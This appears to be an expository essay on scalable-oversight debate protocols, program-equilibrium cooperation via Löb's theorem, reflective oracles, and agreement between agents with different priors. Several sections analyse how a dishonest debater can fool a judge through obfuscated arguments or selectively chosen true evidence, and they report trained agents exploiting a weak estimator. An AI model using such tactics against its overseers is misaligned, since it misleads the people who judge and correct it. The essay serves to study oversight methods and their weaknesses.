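*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits how much computation the honest debater needs. Suppose a calculation takes T steps, some of which are human judgements. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Because Alice has left nothing out, Bob can find any error by going through the steps. Either debater, if honest, needs on the order of T log T steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements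 the judge needs doesn't grow with T.

They also allow for people who would judge the same thing differently. In their example, the debaters review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she thinks it has a clear flaw, and she estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The number of raters needed grows with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to small changes in such probabilities.

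The judge can also decide a debate after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) represents a calculation as a circuit of s gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate where she made a mistake. The judge reads about log₂ s bits to learn which gate he means, and three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, that is 23 bits. Debate can't do much better, since the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

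But Alice has to write out the argument in steps small enough for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the debaters' reasoning is short. In that case, she would have to expand only the part Bob disputes, as she did with the primes, and Bob would have to know which part to dispute.

### Flaws that nobody can find

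Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which they encountered in debates with human debaters and judges. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a randomised primality test and be almost certain that she is wrong, but to find a range that contains a factor, he would have to make progress on factoring the number. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it again and he has to guess again.

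In this case the judge could run the primality test too. In other cases, the judge may be unable to check Bob's reason for doubt. If an argument has 100 steps and Bob can only guess which one is wrong, he loses 99 times in 100. The judge can't reject every argument Bob calls flawed, because Bob could say that about a sound one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Alice divides her claim into subclaims and Bob gives a probability distribution over which of them are true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

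Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1/10 chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his probability is off by only 1/10. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error is at most about 1/100. She therefore gains little from a flaw that she can't locate herself. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and that how much computation he needs depends on how much she has.

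Even when Alice is honest and right, she can be sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument that most studies favour the drug is 4-stable. A chain of q steps that must all be right is q-stable, because an error in any step breaks it.

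Instability also increases the computation the protocol requires. With d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's gains below this, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of ρ^(d+1). The full argument would have about qᵈ steps, so on these bounds the protocol saves work only if ρ is below roughly √q. This condition rules out an ordinary chain of deductions. Even with ρ = 4, q would have to be more than 16, and the bound would then include a factor of 2^(3q) that exceeds 10¹⁵.

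The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error. Even a correct theorem about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that agents will learn them. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information.

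Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two agents of equal ability, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. To change the result, a dishonest Alice must falsify more than that fraction, so the judge can catch her by checking a random sample. If she must falsify at least 5% of the judgements, 90 random checks will catch her about 99% of the time.

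The full method is more complicated because later questions can depend on earlier answers, and Alice has to commit to her answers before the judge chooses which ones to check. No method of this kind works for every computation, because when the result depends on every judgement, one false answer among thousands is enough to change the result, and a small sample will usually miss that answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making such arguments more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

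### True statements chosen to mislead

Alice can also mislead Bob without saying anything false. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole image, while the judge, a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose the pixels that best supported a false answer. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose three pixels each, and the dishonest one had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

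Part of this improvement came from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. In a version where the dishonest debater won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. That is a fairer figure to compare with 59.4%, and debate still did better.

A perfect Bayesian would allow for how Alice chose what to show. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. Alice tosses it ten times and shows Bob three of the tosses, all heads. If she picked them at random, his probability that the coin is biased should rise to about 85%. If her rule was to show three heads whenever she had them, it should rise to only about 51%, because a fair coin gives at least three heads in ten tosses about 95% of the time. Bob can't tell from the three tosses which rule she followed. An opponent who had seen all ten tosses could show him any tails.

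A proof is valid whatever Alice's reason for showing it. Even if she showed Bob the factors of 8,051 only because they helped her win, the number is still composite. But she can choose which proofs to show. If a conjecture depends on ten lemmas, she could prove five of them to Bob and leave out her refutation of the sixth.

The steps Alice shows may also have nothing to do with why she holds her belief. She might have trusted her friend's table and worked out an argument afterwards. This doesn't matter if Bob can check the whole argument, but if he can't, he has to rely partly on her confidence and needs to know where it comes from. Her confidence is additional evidence about the answer if it comes from the table, but if it comes only from the steps she has shown him, it just gives him a reason to think she has checked them.

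This also limits what a debate can do for the debaters. Bob may find a false step in Alice's argument and win over the judge, but if Alice never relied on that step, she will be as sure of her conclusion as before. Bob can't tell from the argument alone whether she relied on it, though he might be able to if he could read her whole program.

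## What can agents learn by reading each other's source code?

If Alice and Bob are programs and each can read the other's code, Bob can find out what Alice would announce in any situation by running her program on the evidence she would have, so he doesn't have to assume that she reasons perfectly. In the nine-state example, Bob wrongly ruled out state 4 because he didn't know that Alice would miss an inference there. If he had run her program for state 4, he would have seen that she repeats 1/3 there too, and he wouldn't have ruled it out.

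Simulation works in the standard protocol because the agents take turns. Alice's second announcement depends on Bob's first, which depends on her first, which depends only on her evidence. But if they have to answer at the same time, and each answer depends on the other's, Alice runs Bob's program, which runs Alice's, which runs Bob's, and so on, so neither ever answers.

Most work on this problem uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary players who meet only once have a strong reason to defect. A program that can read its opponent's code can instead make its choice depend on the opponent's.

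### Simulation that stops at random

The regress ends if each program has a small chance of answering without simulating the other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) mentions a mutual simulation approach by Caspar Oesterheld. In a simple version, the program cooperates immediately with probability 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, they run nested simulations until one copy cooperates without simulating, which takes 20 copies on average. The rest copy that choice, so both players always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only 5% of the time.

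The outcome depends entirely on what the programs do by default when they stop early. If that default were to defect, both would always defect. The method also gives Alice only one sample of what Bob might do. If each program ran the other twice to get a better estimate, the simulations could multiply forever unless each program had at least a 50% chance of stopping.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle would let Alice learn the probability of Bob's choice without running his program. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a kind that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Alice submits a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is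 exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. By trying different values of p, Alice can find the probability as precisely as she likes.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where a random answer is allowed.

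The same thing happens in matching pennies. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads, and plays the best reply. The only consistent solution is that both show heads with probability 1/2.

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem, which concerns Bayesians who play a game repeatedly. A player's policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that the players eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally given their beliefs and each player's prior gives the others' actual policies positive probability (a grain of truth). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

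It is hard to find a class of policies for which this works. If Alice has a prior over some class, her best policy may lie outside it, and Bob, with a prior over the same class, would then give her policy probability zero. Suppose the class for a repeated prisoner's dilemma contains only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian's best policy is always in this class. But if we add the policy of copying the other player's last move, the best policy may lie outside the larger class.

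Leike and colleagues' class contains every policy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable policies and the optimal policies of Bayesians with priors over the class. Alice and Bob can therefore each give the other's policy positive probability, although neither is more powerful than the other, and their priors can differ. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully or correctly prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

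No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one with a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, but the program never shows when a guess is close enough. All the agents must also use the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can give different answers about programs that might run forever. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

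Even with a grain of truth, the agents may learn only about what actually happens. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing the game. Alice repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads. She could win every round by always showing heads, and he could do better by changing his play. But under each player's prior, any departure from this routine would probably mean earning nothing ever again, so neither tries it. Agents avoid this problem if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while, and picking again. The probability that each agent's policy is close to the best reply then approaches 1.

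### Cooperation by proof

An agent can also try to prove what the other will do instead of simulating it. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. They are in a program equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program. In the simplest cooperative example, each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. But two such programs would defect against each other if their code differed even slightly.

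*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs. If everything these axioms prove is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

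Löb's theorem rules out the outcome in which two FairBots both defect because neither found a proof, even though that outcome might seem as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let S be a proof system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let □φ be the statement that S contains a proof of φ. By the theorem, if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

To prove this, we construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if S proves this statement, then φ". Arithmetic allows such self-reference because it can encode statements and proofs as numbers. Suppose S proves ψ. Then S proves □ψ → φ. S also proves □ψ, since checking a given proof is a routine calculation, so S proves φ. We can carry out this argument within S itself, so S proves

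□ψ → □φ.

By assumption, S proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ. That is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ as well, and φ follows.

Now let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates and B the statement that Bob's does. From the two programs' code, S can prove

□B → A and □A → B.

A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, and both programs would then cooperate. S therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B", so both searches find a proof and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The result makes two FairBots a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 2 against FairBot.

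The argument depends only on what the programs do, so the programs can be written in different languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything the argument requires.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot needs unlimited time to be sure that no proof exists. Critch and colleagues study versions that search only proofs of up to k characters. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is the limited version of FairBot, and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses the rule. If k is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems more generous.

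Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% wrongly expected both programs to find no proof of cooperation and defect. The usual reasoning is that a proof that Bob cooperates must include a proof that he finds a proof that Alice cooperates, and so on, in an infinite chain that could never fit into k characters. A self-referential statement like ψ avoids this chain.

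The results depend on a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters. Suppose S proves that, for every k above some threshold,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then S proves p(k) for every k above some other threshold. For two DUPOCs, f(k) = k and p(k) is the statement that they cooperate. For two CUPODs, it is the statement that they defect.

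The agents can cooperate without being certain of each other's choices. In a randomized version, each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, or 90% if q is 0.95.

It is less clear how much computation the search needs. Checking strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Programs that tried the theorem's proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, but this works only if their programmers anticipated the kind of opponent they meet. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a better search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they list building them as an open problem. They also leave open how long the proofs must be in general. DUPOC cooperates only when it finds a short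 proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it will defect against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled for such a proof.

### Agreement about actions and about facts

When two FairBots cooperate, each correctly believes that the other will. But this belief is self-fulfilling, because each cooperates as a result of proving that the other will. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what two programs prove about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each announce "prime" if they can prove that the other will, and "composite" otherwise. The argument for the FairBots shows that both will announce "prime" whatever the number is, even if it is a composite number such as 8,051. If we swap the two words in their code, both will always announce "composite". They predict each other perfectly, but their announcements contain no information about the number.

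Agents can even cooperate while holding contradictory beliefs about mathematics. Barasz and colleagues describe two FairBots that reason from Peano arithmetic plus one extra axiom. One adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that it is inconsistent. Each can prove from Peano arithmetic alone that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Reading code can lead to agreement about outside facts if the program's output depends on those facts. If Alice's program divides a number by every possible factor, Bob can prove that it outputs "prime" only for primes, so he can rely on her answer. If her program estimates a probability from evidence, he can work out from the code what she would announce after each possible observation, which is what he needs for the standard protocol. But he can't see what she has observed unless he can also read her memory.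 Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

### Why Bob can't trust every proof in advance

Bob can copy any proof he finds in Alice's memory and check it as he would any single argument. Accepting her theorems without checking them would save time. Suppose both agents use S, and Bob has verified that Alice's program reports φ only when it has found a proof of φ in S. When she reports φ, he knows □φ. To conclude φ, he needs □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if S proves φ. So unless Bob could prove φ without her, he can't establish in advance that Alice would be right about φ.

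If Bob could prove that everything Alice proves is true, he could prove that if Alice proves "0 = 1", then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent S can't prove that everything Alice proves is true. The case of "0 = 1" is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Bob has the same difficulty with his own future proofs, so the problem isn't that Alice is a different agent.

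Bob can still prove that a particular program is correct, such as the one that tries every factor. Alice's report is also still useful, since he knows that a search for a proof of φ would eventually succeed. Proofs of limited length are another partial exception. For any fixed length, S can prove that if φ has a proof that short, then φ is true, by checking every string of that length. If one of them proves φ, then φ follows, and if none does, the conditional is trivially true. But the number of strings grows exponentially with the length, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem rules out a single argument that covers every length.

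The obstacle also affects what the cooperating programs can prove about each other. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, a proof in S that some statement has no proof would also prove that S is consistent, so S never proves that a statement has no proof. Suppose a DUPOC meets a CUPOD, with no limit on proof length. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that CUPOD will cooperate. That would be a proof that CUPOD's search fails, so DUPOC defects. CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that DUPOC's search fails, so it cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same outcome for large finite k but can't prove it. With finite k, S can prove that no short proof exists by checking all the candidates, though that proof may be very long.

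### Proposed remedies

An agent can trust a weaker system than its own. Barasz and colleagues use this in PrudentBot, a program meant to correct a flaw in FairBot, which cooperates with programs that always cooperate when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot meets the second condition, but only because Peano arithmetic contains no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. To prove the second condition, PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It then cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

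Bob could similarly add to S the axiom that everything S proves is true, and then accept Alice's theorems without checking their proofs. But Alice can't trust Bob in the same way. If each system could prove that the other's theorems are true, Alice's system would prove that Bob's is consistent, and Bob's system would prove that hers does so. Since Bob's system also proves that her theorems are true, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

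In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for a logic of knowledge and belief that avoids the obstacle. If agents can reason about self-referential statements like ψ, the derivation of Löb's theorem also applies to what they know, since it otherwise requires only logical omniscience and positive introspection. If the agents also know that whatever they know is true, they know everything, including contradictions.

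Aumann's agents have all of these properties, yet his framework is consistent because no event in it corresponds to such a statement. Suppose E were the event that Alice doesn't know E. If one of her cells lies inside E, she knows E there, so by the definition of E the cell must lie outside it. If the cell doesn't lie inside E, she doesn't know E there, so by the same definition the cell must lie inside it. No set of states satisfies both conditions. Ahrenbach replies that common knowledge already involves self-reference, since a fact is common knowledge when it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. But Aumann's framework contains common knowledge without containing E. The obstacle is harder to avoid for agents that reason about programs, because arithmetic supplies the self-referential statements.

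One option is to give up the general principle that whatever an agent knows or believes is true. Ahrenbach cites the logician Raymond Smullyan's "modest" reasoners, who are confident in the particular beliefs they can prove but not in their beliefs as a whole. Ahrenbach instead keeps the principle that knowledge is true and drops positive introspection. In one of his two Löb-safe logics, an agent believes something only if her beliefs don't rule out that she knows it. In the other, she believes it only if her knowledge doesn't rule that out.

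This doesn't seem to solve the problem for knowledge. Take the statement "Alice doesn't know this statement". If she knew it, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. She therefore doesn't know it, which makes it true. But we have now proved the statement, and in both of Ahrenbach's logics she knows whatever the logic proves, so she does know it. Philosophers call this contradiction the paradox of the knower. The argument doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's models show that the logics are consistent only when the language contains no such statements.

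Dropping positive introspection can also prevent agreement. Lederman's five-state example showed that two agents can have common knowledge of different posteriors if one of them lacks it. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents who use his logics would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof that FairBots cooperate doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on Löb's theorem.

Bob can avoid the obstacle by trusting Alice's theorems without being certain of them. If Bob has checked a thousand of Alice's proofs and found no mistake, he can give her next theorem a high probability before he reads the proof, as he would with the result of a reliable primality test.

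## What if the agents start from different priors?

If Bob can read Alice's program, he can read her prior, but learning that it differs from his own may not bring them closer. In the primality example, the Bob with a different prior over composites ended at 7.5%, while Alice ended at 13.9%. Before they read each other's code, each might have blamed the gap on a mistake or a hidden observation. Once they have read it, they know the gap comes from their priors, and neither has a reason to change their estimate.

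Bob can't treat Alice's prior as evidence in a standard Bayesian model. Hanson (2006) points out in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that each agent's prior is the same in every state of such a model, so it is always common knowledge, and Bob can't rule out any state by learning Alice's. To learn about the number from her prior, Bob would need to judge how likely she was to have that prior if the number is prime, and how likely if it is composite.

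### Where a prior comes from

Hanson allows for such views by adding an earlier stage, before anyone has a prior. A state at this stage consists of an ordinary state and a list of each agent's prior. An agent's pre-prior is a probability distribution over these combined states. It describes what she would think about how agents get their priors, such as through genes or upbringing. Agents may have different pre-priors.

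Hanson's pre-rationality condition links the two stages. If q is Alice's pre-prior, then for every event E and every possible pair of priors,

q(E | Alice gets p_A and Bob gets p_B) = p_A(E).

Alice's prior must therefore equal her pre-prior updated on who got which prior. Since p_B doesn't appear on the right, she can learn nothing about E from Bob's prior once she knows her own.

Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open (and infinite) or closed. Suppose Alice gives "open" a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. Under the condition, Alice's pre-prior must give "open" a probability of 0.8 if they got the priors they did and 0.3 if those priors had been swapped. If she thinks the two assignments were equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that she had a 73% chance of getting the higher prior in an open universe and only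 a 22% chance in a closed one. She must believe that her prior is correlated with the truth and that Bob's is correlated with it only through its connection with hers, while Bob must believe the same of his own prior and hers.

If Alice instead thinks that an open universe is equally likely under either assignment, the condition requires 0.8 to equal 0.3. So agents who satisfy the condition and hold this belief about how their priors were assigned must have the same prior. Hanson argues that most people hold a similar belief about genes. Under Mendel's rules, a child is no more likely to inherit a gene for optimism in a world where optimism is justified than in one where it isn't, and no more likely to inherit it than her sister is.

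### Can an agent become pre-rational?

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski discusses a counterexample by Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about other coins, which seems absurd. If it doesn't, it violates Hanson's pre-rationality condition without breaking any law of probability. Dai concluded that pre-rationality assumes a rational creator, but Hanson replied that he didn't see the connection.

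Demski takes the condition to apply after an agent has learned how its prior arose. On this reading, someone who discovers that her optimism is genetic should adjust towards the average for the species, and can then regard the remaining influences on her beliefs as sound. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with a robot that knows about the toss and keeps its probability of 2/3, but objects that the condition doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. A designer could program a robot to repair its beliefs when it learns that a cosmic ray has altered its memory, but Hanson doesn't say what kind of prior would make an agent do this.

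Demski also doubts that a constraint on pre-priors can influence an agent that has no pre-prior. A theorist adds the pre-prior to describe the agent, which never uses it to make decisions.

A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies under the post that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to ask for at once, and that researchers can make progress by collecting constraints. Demski answers that Dai's question is narrower, because Dai's robot is already a perfect Bayesian. Demski compares the paper to John Nash's first proposal of his equilibrium, which didn't need to explain how players would reach it. But Demski adds that a lasting failure to explain how agents become pre-rational would count against pre-rationality as a condition.

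Another commenter sees no reason to think the species average is better than one's own prior. Someone who has checked her predictions against outcomes has already corrected for any inherited optimism. This is a good reply for questions with a long record, but the astronomers have only one universe to check. Hanson's argument gives them a reason to distrust the difference between 0.8 and 0.3, but no reason to adopt a particular number, since any shared number would remove the difference.

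### Betting without changing one's mind

Alice and Bob also have a financial reason to act as if they agreed. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the universe is open. Bob will sell one for 35 cents because he thinks it is worth 30, and Alice will pay 75 cents because she thinks it is worth 80. A bookmaker who buys from Bob and sells to Alice makes 40 cents whether or not the universe is open. Alice and Bob could keep that money by trading with each other first.

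How much they trade depends on how much they dislike risk. Suppose each has $100 and values money logarithmically, so that doubling their wealth is always worth the same to them. They will trade at 55 cents a ticket until Alice has about $145 if the universe is open and $44 if it is closed, while Bob has $55 if it is open and $156 if it is closed. Neither then wants another ticket at that price, so to a bookmaker both seem to think the probability is 55%.

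Alice still thinks the universe is 80% likely to be open. She won't pay more than 55 cents for another ticket because an extra dollar is worth less to her in an open universe, where she will already be richer. The bookmaker can observe only her probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar, a product that Nau and McCardle (1991) treat as central to explaining markets. Hanson's later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* adds that we can always rescale probabilities and utilities together without changing any decision, so a modeller can give everyone the same prior by adjusting their utilities. But thinking an event unlikely is different from caring less about what happens if it occurs.

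Bargaining has a similar effect. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. He assumes that its policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, each judged by that player's beliefs. The machine must then evaluate each player's interests using that player's beliefs, and shift priority towards whoever better predicts what it observes. If it starts with equal priorities and observes something to which Alice gave probability 0.8 and Bob 0.3, the ratio of Alice's priority to Bob's becomes 8 to 3. A Bayesian who treated the two priors as rival hypotheses would change the ratio of their probabilities by the same factor.

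*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes such contracts as implicitly settling bets, and notes that the players must remain willing to honour the contracts afterwards. Each player signs because they expect their own beliefs to prove right. The bet also needs an observable outcome. If no observation will ever reveal whether the universe is open, Alice and Bob can't collect on their tickets, and the machine will never have a reason to favour either of them on that question.

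### Priors that are close

If the priors differ only slightly, part of Aumann's theorem still holds. In 2013, Ziv Hellman introduced a measure called prior distance and used it to bound how much agents can expect to gain from betting with each other. When each of two agents has a single prior, the prior distance ν is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the probabilities they give that state. It is 0 if the priors are the same and 2 if no state has positive probability under both.

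Suppose Alice's and Bob's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, and the cell M of the meet contains every state. By Aumann's averaging argument, each agent's posterior equals that agent's prior probability for the event, so the two posteriors can differ by at most ν/2. If neither agent can win or lose more than S dollars on a bet, their expected gains add up to at most νS.

The bound weakens if M has a low prior probability. Suppose Alice's and Bob's priors both give M a probability of 1%, but Alice's puts all of that inside the event and Bob's puts it all outside. If the priors are otherwise the same, the distance between them is only 0.02, yet within M Alice's posterior for the event is 1 and Bob's is 0. Close priors guarantee close posteriors only if the agents haven't learned something that both thought very unlikely.

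### Priors that match where it matters

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace the common prior with a condition on a single event. Each agent has a family of events that she might learn, and a probability distribution for each of them. The distribution for an event gives that event probability 1. If F lies inside G, and E lies inside F, the distributions must also satisfy

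p_G(E) = p_G(F) · p_F(E).

This is the usual rule for conditional probability, except that p_F exists even if p_G(F) is zero.

Local consistency requires Alice and Bob to have the same distribution for the smallest event that contains the true state and belongs to both families. Yang and Brandenburger prove that if this holds, and it is common certainty that Alice gives an event probability a and Bob gives it probability b, then a = b. Common certainty is like common knowledge, with probability 1 in place of knowledge. The theorem also requires each agent to be certain of her own probabilities. Whenever she is certain of some part of an event she might learn, her family must also contain that part.

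In one example, there are four states, a to d. Alice's prior gives a and b probability 1/2 each, and Bob's gives c and d probability 1/2 each, so the priors are as far apart as they can be. But if the true state is a, both learn {a, b}, and the distribution each of them uses after learning that event gives a and b probability 1/2 each, so they agree on the probability of a.

Another example shows why the last condition matters. Alice and Bob have the same prior, which gives d probability 1, but the true state is b. Alice learns {b, c} and is certain of b. Bob learns {a, b, c} and is certain of c. Both events have prior probability zero, so the common prior doesn't constrain what they now believe, and they have common certainty that they disagree about b. If we add everything they are certain of to their families, both families contain {b, c}, but their distributions for it differ, so local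 consistency fails.

With ordinary partitions and no zero probabilities, the smallest shared event is M. Under local consistency, Alice and Bob can then disagree about how likely M was, but they must agree on the relative probabilities of the states inside it, which is all Aumann's proof requires. In the primality example, M contains all five worlds, so local consistency is the same as a common prior, and the Bob who ended at 7.5% doesn't satisfy it.

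### Building a common prior by talking

Nayebi (*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, 2025) asks how long agents with different priors must talk before they agree. N agents work on M tasks. Each task has at most D states and a quantity between 0 and 1 to estimate. The agents reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement when, on every task, every two agents' estimates are within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ. Each agent starts with their own prior and knows every agent's partition.

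His protocol handles one task at a time. The agents exchange messages, which split the cells of their partitions, until a single distribution would produce all their current posteriors. They then adopt that distribution as a common prior, even if none of them held it at the start, and continue with a version of Aaronson's protocol.

Suppose there are three states. Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, and Bob's are {1} and {2, 3}. In {1, 2}, Alice thinks state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. In {2, 3}, Bob thinks state 3 is three times as likely as state 2. A common prior of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 fits both. Any other pair of ratios would also fit some common prior, because Alice's ratio relates states 1 and 2, Bob's relates 2 and 3, and no other ratio constrains 1 and 3. If neither could tell any of the states apart, each would have ratios for all three states, and the two sets would usually conflict.

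Hellman and Dov Samet found a general test for when the ratios can't conflict. It is enough that the total number of cells in all the partitions equals (N − 1)D plus the number of cells in the meet. In the example, four cells equal 3 + 1. Since N partitions of D states can have at most ND cells, the agents need at most about ND splits. Nayebi allows on the order of N messages for each split, because news may have to travel around a ring of agents. His upper bound for the whole process is on the order of

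MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. For two agents and one task, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but if a state consists of a hundred yes-or-no facts, D is more than 10³⁰. Rounding each message to "high", "medium" or "low" doesn't change the order of the bound.

The proof assumes that while the agents disagree, one agent's message will eventually surprise another and split a cell. This doesn't follow without a common prior. In Galanis's two-bit trading example, Alice always announces −1/3 and Bob always announces 1/3, so neither learns anything. They could learn from each other by announcing their bits instead. But the astronomers already have the same data, so no message can split a cell, and they never find a common prior. The upper bound therefore also seems to need the assumption that the agents' combined evidence is detailed enough to resolve the differences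 between their priors.

### How much must they say?

Nayebi also gives a lower bound on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. In his proof, the agents already share a prior. Each holds a private whole number, and they must estimate a quantity proportional to the sum of these numbers. Any two agents need on the order of log(1/ε) bits, and Nayebi multiplies this by the number of pairs.

That step looks wrong, because one message can serve many pairs. Everyone could send a rounded number to one agent, who would send back the rounded total. This takes about 2N messages of roughly log₂(N/ε) bits each, which is far below the bound when N is large. The factor of M is better supported, because each task has its own inputs.

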